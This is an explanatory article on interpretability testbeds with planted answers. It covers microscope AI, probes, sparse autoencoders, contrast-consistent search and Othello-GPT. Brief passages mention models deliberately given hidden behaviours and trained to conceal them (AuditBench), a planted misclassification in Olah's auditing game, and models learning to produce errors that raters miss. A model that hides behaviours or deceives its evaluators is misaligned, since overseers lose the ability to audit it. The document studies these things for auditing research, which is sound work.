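# Confirming Expected Structure and Discovering Unexpected Structure in Interpretability Testbeds with Planted Answers

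## What a planted testbed is and what its analysts know beforehand

Interpretability research studies what neural networks have learned by examining the numbers inside them as well as their outputs. Researchers often try out its methods on a planted testbed, which is a model, or synthetic data standing in for a model's internal numbers, whose builders know some of what it contains because they put it there or chose a task that requires it. This known content is the ground truth, and a method scores well when its output matches it. Most successes on such testbeds confirm something that the analyst had named in advance. How often methods also find structure that nobody was looking for matters a great deal to a proposal called microscope AI.

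### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is the proposal to train a model, study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world, and use that knowledge instead of deploying the model. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger first described it in writing in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post that sets out his understanding of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Nick Cammarata coined the name, and Olah has credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind the proposal.

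The post explains the idea with Google Translate. People normally use it to get a translated sentence. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system, and nobody would need the translations. The approach appeals on safety grounds because many researchers worry about AI agents, which act in the world, whereas a microscope leaves the acting to people. Hubinger later reduced the proposal to two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The first is to train a predictive model on the data one wants to understand, while checking with interpretability tools that the model performs no optimisation of its own. The second is to use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and to let that guide human decisions.

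Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents, and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability. The proposal also depends entirely on the quality of the tools. Suppose a model of patient records has learned an early sign of some disease that no doctor has noticed. An analyst who finds this sign in the model can't check it in a textbook, and if the same method also produces plausible but false signs, only a clinical study will show which are real. So it makes sense to try the method first on a model whose contents somebody knows. Olah's team was already doing a version of this, which it called the auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it classified images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A colleague then had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

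Interpretability methods are valuable for revealing what their users don't already know, but a testbed with planted answers measures how well a method's findings agree with what somebody already knows.

### Reading and editing a network's internals

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a list of numbers called activations. This list is a point $h$ in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers, often hundreds or thousands. A feature is a direction in that space, or a single unit, that researchers think represents one property of the input. If activations lie far along some direction whenever the text is in French and near zero otherwise, that direction is a candidate feature for French.

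In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring that a feature also causally affect the model's behavior. They add that a network may use concepts people have no words for, and that researchers have done little to identify them. A microscope would presumably have to handle some of these concepts.

A supervised probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains on activations to predict a variable for which the analyst supplies labels. The linear version computes

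$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the raw result into a prediction. To find out whether a language model represents tense, an analyst would collect sentences, label each one past or present, record the activations and fit $W$ and $b$. High accuracy on fresh sentences means that tense is readable from the activations. It does not follow that the model uses tense for anything, since the information may be left over from earlier processing. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend a control task with random labels. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points, and the smaller that gap, the less the 95% means.

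A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from the directions that those coefficients pick out. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

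The reconstruction term on the left penalises an inaccurate copy. The sparsity term on the right adds up the sizes of the coefficients and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a copy that uses one coefficient of 3 and has a squared error of 0.2 has a total loss of 0.5. A slightly more accurate copy, with four coefficients of 1 and a squared error of 0.15, has a loss of 0.55, so training favours the sparser copy.

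Someone then has to work out what each direction represents, usually by having a language model look for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists one feature that responds to the Byzantine Empire, even when the text calls it the Eastern Roman Empire or is in French or Spanish. No analyst has to specify such a feature in advance, and it is labelled only after it is found. Barez and colleagues say that researchers designed SAEs for open-ended exploration, and recommend supervised methods when the concept of interest is already fixed.

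An intervention is an edit to a model's activations or weights, made to test whether a proposed structure affects the output. In activation patching, an analyst overwrites some activations with values from another run and measures the change:

$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ might be the score that the model gives to the right answer. Take a model completing a sentence about the capital of France. If activations copied from the same sentence about Italy lower the score for "Paris" from 8 to 1, then $s$ is 7, and the overwritten activations evidently carried something about the country. Other interventions add a multiple of a feature's direction, or delete the part of $h$ that lies along it. A deletion that changes nothing is weak evidence, because the model may store the same information elsewhere as well.

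### Where the known answers come from

There are four main kinds of planted testbed. Game models learn to predict moves from bare lists of moves, as Othello-GPT does for the board game Othello, and the builder assumes that good prediction requires keeping track of the board. Networks trained on arithmetic learn a task with exact rules, such as addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Synthetic activations are artificial data that the builder generates without a language model, by drawing up a list of directions and adding a few of them together at a time. Language models with implanted facts or behaviours are ordinary models that the builder has trained further to treat a false statement as true or act in a peculiar way.

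These testbeds vary a good deal in size and in what their builders plant. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) place 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space, about 34 of which are active in an average sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. *Pando* (2026) implants a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on an input's fields, so the builders know exactly which fields should matter. Builders can also implant a fact by training a model on invented documents that take it for granted. In the experiments in *Believe It or Not* (2025), making the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly mattered more than making them look realistic.

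Knowing the true features in advance lets analysts catch failures they could otherwise miss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features. Three common SAE designs reproduced 67% to 73% of the variation in the data, which looks respectable, but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth design recovered nearly all of them in one setting. On a real language model, analysts could have measured the variation reproduced but not the features recovered because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, nobody knows such a model's true features.

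*SynthSAEBench* and *Pando* both defend their artificiality as a lower bound, because a method that fails under easy conditions is unlikely to succeed under hard ones. That argument is fair, but a method that passes an easy test may still fail a hard one.

### How much the analyst knew, and what came as a surprise

Finding a structure in a model is a different task for an analyst who knows what to look for than for one who doesn't. This reference introduces the scale below, which sorts findings by how much the analysts knew beforehand, from most to least. The studies themselves do not use it.

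1. The analyst knew the variable, and usually had labels for it. Every supervised probe falls here.
2. The analyst knew only the kind of thing: that a model tracks some aspect of a game, say, or holds some false belief about chemistry.
3. The analyst knew only that something was there, as in the auditing game.
4. The analyst knew nothing, and the builder did not expect the finding either.

The boundaries are rough. Sheshadri and colleagues tell their investigator, an AI agent, to find a planted behaviour, but not which one. The agent therefore knows a little more than that something is there, but hardly enough to count as knowing what kind of thing it is.

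A finding can be unexpected in its variable, its encoding or its algorithm. The variable is the property that the network represents. The encoding is the form in which the activations hold that property. For example, a weather model could store temperature in degrees or as a departure from the seasonal average. The algorithm is the steps by which the network gets from its variables to an output. Here, unanticipated structure means a variable, an encoding or an algorithm that neither the analyst nor the testbed's builder had specified.

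Testbeds differ in how much room they leave for unexpected structure. With synthetic activations, the builder specifies every direction, so anything else an SAE produces is a mistake, apart from accidents of sampling. The builder of an arithmetic network knows its inputs and outputs but hasn't chosen how it calculates. Further training on a language model fixes what the model should do but not how it does it, and the model still contains everything it learned before.

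A discovery can involve a familiar concept. Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer. For example, a researcher may understand surprise but not have foreseen that it predicts clicks on a headline.

### One model, four analysts

In a hypothetical example of these distinctions, a builder trains a small network on ten years of logs from a hospital lift. Each entry records a button press or a stop, and the network predicts the next entry. The lift keeps going in one direction while there are calls that way, then reverses. The network therefore needs the direction of travel to predict well, but the logs don't record it. The builder treats this direction as the planted answer.

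The builder tells Ruth all of this and gives her a label, up or down, for every moment. She trains a linear probe, which gets nearly every new case right. When she pushes the activations along the probe's direction, the predicted stop moves from a floor above the lift to a floor below it. This is good evidence that the network represents direction and uses it, which confirms what the builder told her.

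Tomas is told only that the network tracks something about the state of the lift, which could be its position, direction, load or the calls still waiting. He trains an SAE, checks when each feature activates, and finds one feature for upward trips and another for downward ones. Ines is told only that the builder planted something. Her SAE contains the same two features among hundreds of others that are just as real, and she has to decide which of them could be what the builder planted.

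Goran gets the network with no hint. He notices a feature that stays active for several minutes at a time, during which the lift passes waiting calls without stopping. He telephones the hospital and learns that porters carry a key that sends the lift straight to the operating theatres. The builder had never heard of it. The porters had known about the key for years, so the concept was familiar, and the discovery was its role in predicting the lift's next stop. If Goran had reported the direction of travel instead, he would have recovered a planted answer blind, which is impressive but is not unanticipated structure. If Ruth had found the key by chance while testing her probe, it would have counted as unexpected for her too, because the degree of foreknowledge is a property of the finding, not of the analyst.

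Ruth may also have missed something about the variable she was checking. Suppose the network stores the lift's current floor, $c$, and the floor where the lift will turn round, $t$, rather than the direction itself. The sign of $t - c$ gives the direction, and a linear probe can compute that difference. Ruth's probe would be just as accurate, and she would never learn that the encoding differed from the one she had assumed. (One could instead call the turning floor a new variable; the distinction depends partly on how one describes the network.) The algorithm might also differ from the one she and the builder suppose, in which the network first determines a direction and then searches that way for the next call. Patching at different layers could show that the network finds the nearest call above and the nearest call below in parallel, and uses the direction only at the end to choose between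 them.

The builder's answer key lists only the direction of travel. Ruth gets full marks under it, and Goran's report about the porters' key counts as a false positive.

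## What labels provide and what can be found without them

In the lift example, Ruth could train her probe only because the builder gave her labels. Labels can come from a calculation, an instrument or a person's judgement, but somebody must already have the variable in mind. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes probes as tests for a property named in advance.

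Probes need labels, and this limits what they can show about microscope AI, which is most valuable where no labels exist. In the earlier example, a model of patient records has learned an early sign of a disease. Researchers know which patients later fell ill, so they can label the records and probe for future illness. A successful probe would show that the model predicts the disease, but it would not reveal the early sign, which is what doctors would want from a microscope. Researchers cannot label the records that contain the sign because nobody has noticed it.

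Probes can still provide new facts about individual cases. If a hospital can afford an expensive blood test for only a thousand patients, a probe trained on those results might read the same quantity from the model's activations for everyone else. The hospital would then learn something about each of those other patients without discovering a new variable.

### How quickly the possibilities outrun a list

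An analyst without labels could try guessing variables. If the analyst considers only yes-or-no variables, $N$ inputs allow $2^N$ of them, because each variable assigns a yes or a no to every input. Three inputs allow 8 variables, 20 allow about a million, 40 allow about a trillion, and 300 allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A list of a million guesses would cover 95% of the possibilities for 20 inputs and less than a millionth of them for 40.

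The count overstates the difficulty, since nearly all of these variables are arbitrary patterns that there is no reason for a network to represent. There are far fewer simple rules. If a patient record has 100 yes-or-no fields, about 1.3 million rules specify the answers to three of them, and a computer could test every one. About 2.4 billion rules specify the answers to five. A person would think of a few dozen, and the model may use something that isn't a rule of this form.

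### Separating factors without labels

The alternative is a method that needs no guesses. Well before SAEs became popular, researchers studied what such methods can guarantee, under the name of disentanglement. For example, pictures of a simple object might vary in its size, position and colour. A disentangled representation encodes these factors separately, so changing the object's size changes only one number in the representation.

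Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from the data alone. A small example gives the idea. Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent factors that follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, and define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

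Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who has $u$ and $v$ can work out $a$ and $b$, so either pair could have generated the same pictures. If $a$ is size and $b$ is brightness, the pictures alone give no reason to prefer them to the mixtures $u$ and $v$. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent continuous factors. Infinitely many scrambled versions, in which every new factor depends on every old one, fit the data equally well.

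Locatello and colleagues allowed that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The method has to assume the right structure, and they argued that researchers should state such assumptions openly.

Their experiment used seven planted testbeds, which were sets of images with known generating factors. On each, they trained six disentanglement methods at six strengths with 50 random starting points, producing more than 12,000 models. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

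Some of the runs did well, then, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to pick them out without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tried using labels on one dataset to choose settings for another. These settings did at least as well as a random choice 59% of the time, or 55% if the scoring measure changed too. A coin toss would give about half. Anyone using a microscope on an unfamiliar subject would be in the same position, with some good runs among many and no answer key to tell them apart. (The models were image networks of a kind that predates today's SAEs, so the percentages don't carry over, but the problem of choosing does.)

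### Looking for truth by its consistency

One way to supply the missing assumption is to describe how a variable behaves without giving its values. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this with truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, then "no" is wrong, so the probabilities that each is right should add up to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), finds a direction in the activations that yields probabilities with this property.

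The analyst starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A language model processes both versions and the analyst records the activations. Subtracting the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and likewise for "No", removes much of the difference that comes merely from the last word. A linear probe then turns the two versions into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible on average:

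$$\mathcal{L} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. Without the right-hand term, a probe could make the left-hand one zero by outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so better answers could evidently be recovered from the model's activations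 than from its output.

These results are encouraging for a microscope, but Burns and colleagues already knew which variable they wanted and didn't know only its values. CCS therefore belongs at the first of the four degrees of foreknowledge.

But many other variables pass the same test. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any assignment of yes and no to the questions, however arbitrary, some probe achieves the lowest possible loss. Let $h$ be 1 for the questions assigned a yes and 0 for the others, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. For $N$ questions, all $2^N$ variables counted earlier therefore fit perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues add that training would not necessarily find such probes, and that a linear probe might not be able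 to express them.

To see what CCS training does find, researchers planted distractors in the prompts. In one experiment, they took film reviews, whose sentiment CCS normally classifies well, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and many CCS runs identified the added word every time. In another, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't include Alice's view of the example being classified, and stated only that she always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs then gave her wrong answer for companies, though other label-free methods mostly gave the right one.

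Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent. They expect better consistency tests to have similar trouble, because representing the beliefs of many people is useful for a language model, and each person's beliefs may be roughly consistent. They also don't think labels easily solve the problem. Labels are especially hard to get when a system knows things that people don't, and there is no settled procedure for distinguishing what a model knows from what its users think it knows.

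The banana result is more encouraging for someone looking for unexpected structure, because the method found a real variable in the activations, the added word, without a label. The mistake was to call that variable knowledge. Even the name "Alice's opinion" is uncertain, because the probe might only be detecting whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. Working without labels lets an analyst find a variable without naming it first, but the analyst still has to identify it correctly.

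### When the data allow only one answer

Statisticians call a variable identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from trivial differences such as the order of a list. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example where this fails, in which a network's activations take only two values, $u$ and $v$, each half the time. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one producing $u$ and the other $v$. Another is that one concept is present three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, while the other always produces $v$. Under the second explanation, a $v$ is equally likely to have come from either concept, but both explanations produce identical data, so more data would not help to choose between them. Their general theorem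 shows that the answer is unique when the assumptions about the concepts, combined with those about how concepts produce activations, rule out every other answer.

SAEs assume sparsity, which resolves the scrambling problem in some cases. If $a$ and $b$ are usually zero and rarely active together, most of the data lie along two lines. A point on either line takes one coefficient to describe with the original factors but two with the mixtures $u$ and $v$, so the sparsity term favours the originals.

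Several recent theorems make this precise under further assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features if they are so sparse that two are almost never present at once. The theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) applies even if the number of features is unknown, as it usually is. It assumes a limit on how many features one data point contains, and at least as many data points as features.

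In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few feature directions, that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the data contain a rich variety of combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, any other exact dictionary must have more directions in total or use more of them at once. A smaller dictionary would need to use at least twice as many at once for some input. They also prove that SAEs too small to hold every feature should still find the most common ones, which predicts that features in small SAEs will reappear in larger ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. This supports the theory on a test it could easily have failed, since researchers have often reported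 that SAE features change with size and starting point. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge that the uniqueness theorem does not prove that the features they assume exist.

An earlier question is whether the network itself holds the true variables in a readable form. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that the best possible classifier network stores the variables relevant to its labels as linear mixtures, provided that the labels depend on them in a particular log-linear way and the network has enough dimensions. With further assumptions, including sparsity, a dictionary method can recover the individual variables. With too few dimensions, the best encoding is generally nonlinear and the guarantee fails. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a related result for language models, that their activations linearly mix the log-probabilities of concepts. It assumes that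 the possible outputs are diverse and that the text almost completely determines which concepts are present. The second assumption seems reasonable for the language a text is in but doubtful for its author's intentions.

Nobody knows a real model's true variables, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, settle for a weaker, measurable property, namely whether two training runs give nearly the same directions and coefficients. They treat it as a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree cannot both be right. Agreement doesn't establish that the runs found the true variables, because both may share the same mistaken assumption, and *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) contains a proof that recovering the true variables is strictly harder than getting the same answer twice. Nelson and colleagues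 also show that agreement on the directions alone isn't enough, because with some dictionaries two SAEs can rebuild the data equally well while activating different features on the same input.

Interventions may not be enough to choose between rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applied strict causal tests to small trained networks and found that many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and that any one circuit had several valid interpretations.

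The theorems are still useful because they give researchers conditions to test. But Shi and colleagues warn that a theorem applies to a model only if the model meets its assumptions or someone proves that violating them does no harm. They add that giving a feature a recognisable name is not evidence of either. They also cite quantities in language models that vary along curves rather than single directions, so the linear assumption fails for at least part of what these models contain.

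### Longer lists, named hypotheses and asking the model

How much the lack of labels matters depends partly on who proposes the hypotheses. A language model can propose a million and label the examples for each, so no person needs to have thought of the right variable. Using more inputs makes chance matches rare. With 20 inputs, a million random guesses would produce on average about one perfect match to any given variable, while with 40 inputs the expected number is about one in a million. Long lists of hypotheses should work best for familiar concepts in unexpected roles, and might well have included the porters' key in the lift example. They help less with a concept that nobody has words for, because the model that generates them has learned from what people have written.

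Much good science tests hypotheses that somebody named first. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the irregular orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle found Neptune close to that position. A doctor who suspects that irregular sleep precedes a disease could likewise label sleep patterns and probe a model for them, and would learn something from either result. Successes on planted testbeds support this use, since they show that probes give the right answer when the answer is known. Probing used this way would be a narrower microscope than the one Hubinger described, limited to questions people already think to ask.

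The most practical objection is that if a model can state what it knows, people can ask it instead of studying its internals. If a language model writes out a proof, mathematicians or a proof checker can verify it without examining the model's activations. People can also test a drug or run an experiment that the model proposes. For such knowledge, asking takes less work than any method in this section, and it becomes more attractive as models get better at explaining themselves. Asking is less safe where people can't check the answer. Burns and colleagues argue that training on human text can teach a model to repeat common misconceptions, and that training on human approval can teach it to produce errors its raters don't notice. A model may also rely on regularities it can't put into words, much as native speakers follow grammar rules they can't state.

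Many models can't answer questions. A chess engine outputs a move and an estimate of who is winning, a protein model outputs a predicted structure, and a weather model outputs a forecast. People or a language model can try more inputs and study the results, but the language model would be an outside observer without access to the reasons for the other model's outputs. Microscope AI has the fewest alternatives for models like these, which include AlphaZero, an engine in which researchers have looked for chess concepts new to grandmasters.

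## Probing experiments on board games and implanted facts

Othello-GPT, which predicts the next move in the board game Othello from the earlier ones, is another model that people can't question. Researchers have been probing it since 2022. The first team showed that it tracks the board, but the labels they gave their probes led them to a wrong conclusion about how it does so.

### The first probes of Othello-GPT

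Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the player then flips the trapped discs. A disc may change colour several times during a game. The list of moves doesn't record these flips, so working out the board's state from the moves takes some calculation.

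Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it only sequences of square names, such as D3, without the rules or a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization alone can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that open at C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

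They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Non-linear probes, which have an extra layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the model's best layer.

As a baseline, Li and colleagues probed an untrained network with random weights. Linear probes on it were wrong 27% to 29% of the time, and non-linear probes 25% to 26%. Training the network therefore reduced the error rate by about 7 percentage points for linear probes and nearly 25 for non-linear ones. The baseline is also some evidence against a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises, that the non-linear probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. The random network preserves some traces of the moves, so a probe that could compute the board from such traces should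 have done better on it.

To test whether the model used the board state, the researchers changed its activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included or legal move left out as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They also worked for boards that could never arise in legal play, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Li and colleagues concluded that the model used an internal representation of the board, and that this representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

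### The same squares with different labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. Linear probes with these labels were up to 99.6% accurate. With black and white labels, non-linear probes reached 98.7% and linear probes about 75%. Always choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game would give 61.8%.

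In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own model of the same size and found the same contrast. Their linear results appear below with the non-linear results of Li and colleagues, converted from error rates.

| Layer | Black, white or empty: linear, % accurate (Hazineh and colleagues) | Black, white or empty: non-linear, % accurate (Li and colleagues) | Mine, yours or empty: linear, % accurate (Hazineh and colleagues) |
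|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

The two original papers report different probe accuracies for the random network. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for linear probes, about what guessing among three options would give. The error rates in the earlier paper correspond to accuracies of 71% to 73%. The higher range is the safer baseline, since a probe that always picked the most common state would beat 37%. An accuracy of 99% is far above both ranges.

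The new labels also made the interventions simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could add the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer without gradual adjustment. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

### Why a linear probe could not find the colour

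The reason for the failure fits in a few lines. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $p$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. When black is about to move, my discs are the black ones, and when white is, my discs are the white ones. If the colour $c$ is $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, then

$$c = m \times p .$$

Suppose the activations hold $m$ and $p$ along separate directions. A linear probe computes $am + bp + k$ and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. There are two ways for a disc to be black, $m = p = 1$ and $m = p = -1$, so the probe needs

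$$a + b + k > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + k > 0 .$$

Adding these gives $k > 0$. The two ways for a disc to be white need

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a + b + k < 0 ,$$

and adding these gives $k < 0$. No value of $k$ does both. A non-linear probe can manage with two hidden units, because

$$\max(0,\, m + p) + \max(0,\, -m - p)$$

is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

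This also roughly accounts for the 75%. Empty squares are easy to recognise because a square stays occupied once someone has played there, and Nanda and colleagues found that the model had computed which squares were empty by the middle of its first layer. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc at random would have an accuracy of $0.47 + 0.53 \times 0.5$, or about 73%.

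An analyst who suspected that the turn mattered could have checked by splitting the data by whose turn it was. A linear probe for colour works both on positions where black is about to move ($c = m$) and on positions where white is about to move ($c = -m$), but the two probes point in opposite directions. These directions cancel when one probe is trained on all the positions.

Li and colleagues identified the right variable and were right that the model used it. They were wrong about how the model encoded it, because their label mixed a disc's owner with whose turn it was. Their interventions did not reveal the mistake, since edits based on the black-and-white probe worked almost as well as edits based on the better label. If they had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the model hardly tracked the board.

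Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white are the obvious categories to a person looking at an Othello board, but mine and yours are more useful to a network that must predict moves for both players in turn. They also imagine a model that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. An analyst probing for distance would call the encoding non-linear, although the formula uses squared distance. A person could find the better label in Othello by thinking about the rules, but someone probing a protein model for an unfamiliar property would have no rules to work from. A failed linear probe could then mean that the property was absent or that the label combined two things the model represents separately.

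The 75% was weaker evidence than it looked, even for some representation of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how much of the board one can predict from who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, ignoring every flip. This baseline was 80% accurate for black, white and empty. Garg's linear probe scored 74%, so nothing in its score required the model to have computed a flip. To compare probes, Garg measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score a probe closes:

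$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}} .$$

The linear probe for black and white scores about $-0.3$, a non-linear one scores 0.45, and the linear probe for mine and yours scores 0.92.

### Two surprises

Nanda and colleagues also reported two unexpected findings, one of which was that the model represents which discs the latest move flipped. Linear probes for this reached an F1 score of 97 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed flips and false alarms. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs changed the predicted moves much as if the flip had not happened, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit.

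The finding was surprising because knowing which discs were flipped is most useful to a system that updates a running board after every move. A transformer would need about 60 layers to update a board that way through a whole game, and this one has eight. One of the researchers still had to think of looking for flipped discs, label them in thousands of positions and train the probe to find them.

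If the model first works out the board and then uses it to choose moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. The researchers compared the first layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right with the first at which the model's top predictions were all legal. The other surprise was that, from about move 30 onwards, the legal moves often came first. The effect persisted when the test required only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make each move legal.

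Late in a game, most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board may be enough. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggested that the model has several circuits for choosing moves, though they did not isolate the shortcut. This is the best example of unanticipated structure in the early Othello work, and they found it by comparing two quantities they already knew how to measure.

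### Othello research in 2025 and 2026

Most later studies start from the mine-and-yours labels and examine what else the model does with the board. Jennifer Lin and others found that some individual neurons follow explicit rules. One neuron is active when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it updates the model's record of who owns the neighbouring squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later automated the search for such neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree of up to four successive yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5 of the model's eight layers (counting from zero), the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons.

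Singh and colleagues tested the trees by switching off the neurons that supposedly recognise one pattern that makes a move legal. When squares near the centre were excluded, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the model still gave the move some probability in most positions, so they infer that the model has other mechanisms they missed. The questions in their trees came from a fixed list of features: the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The flipped feature had surprised researchers in 2023, but by 2025 it was a standard item on this list.

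In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on two versions of Othello at once. One variant flips only the outermost trapped discs, another removes trapped discs from the board, and a third keeps the rules but scrambles the names of the squares. The researchers probed for whether each square was mine, yours or empty in each game. In either variant with changed rules, a direction learned from ordinary Othello could edit the model's representation of the board almost as well as a direction learned from that variant. The model therefore used much the same representation for both games.

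The directions for the scrambled game had an average similarity of only 0.03 to those for ordinary Othello, but this rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation of one set onto the other. Some of that rise comes from being free to choose the rotation, since even shuffled directions reached 0.68 this way. Chawla and colleagues then took activations from an ordinary game, applied a single rotation, and let the model continue. The model predicted the right moves for the scrambled game almost perfectly when the rotation was applied at any layer except the last.

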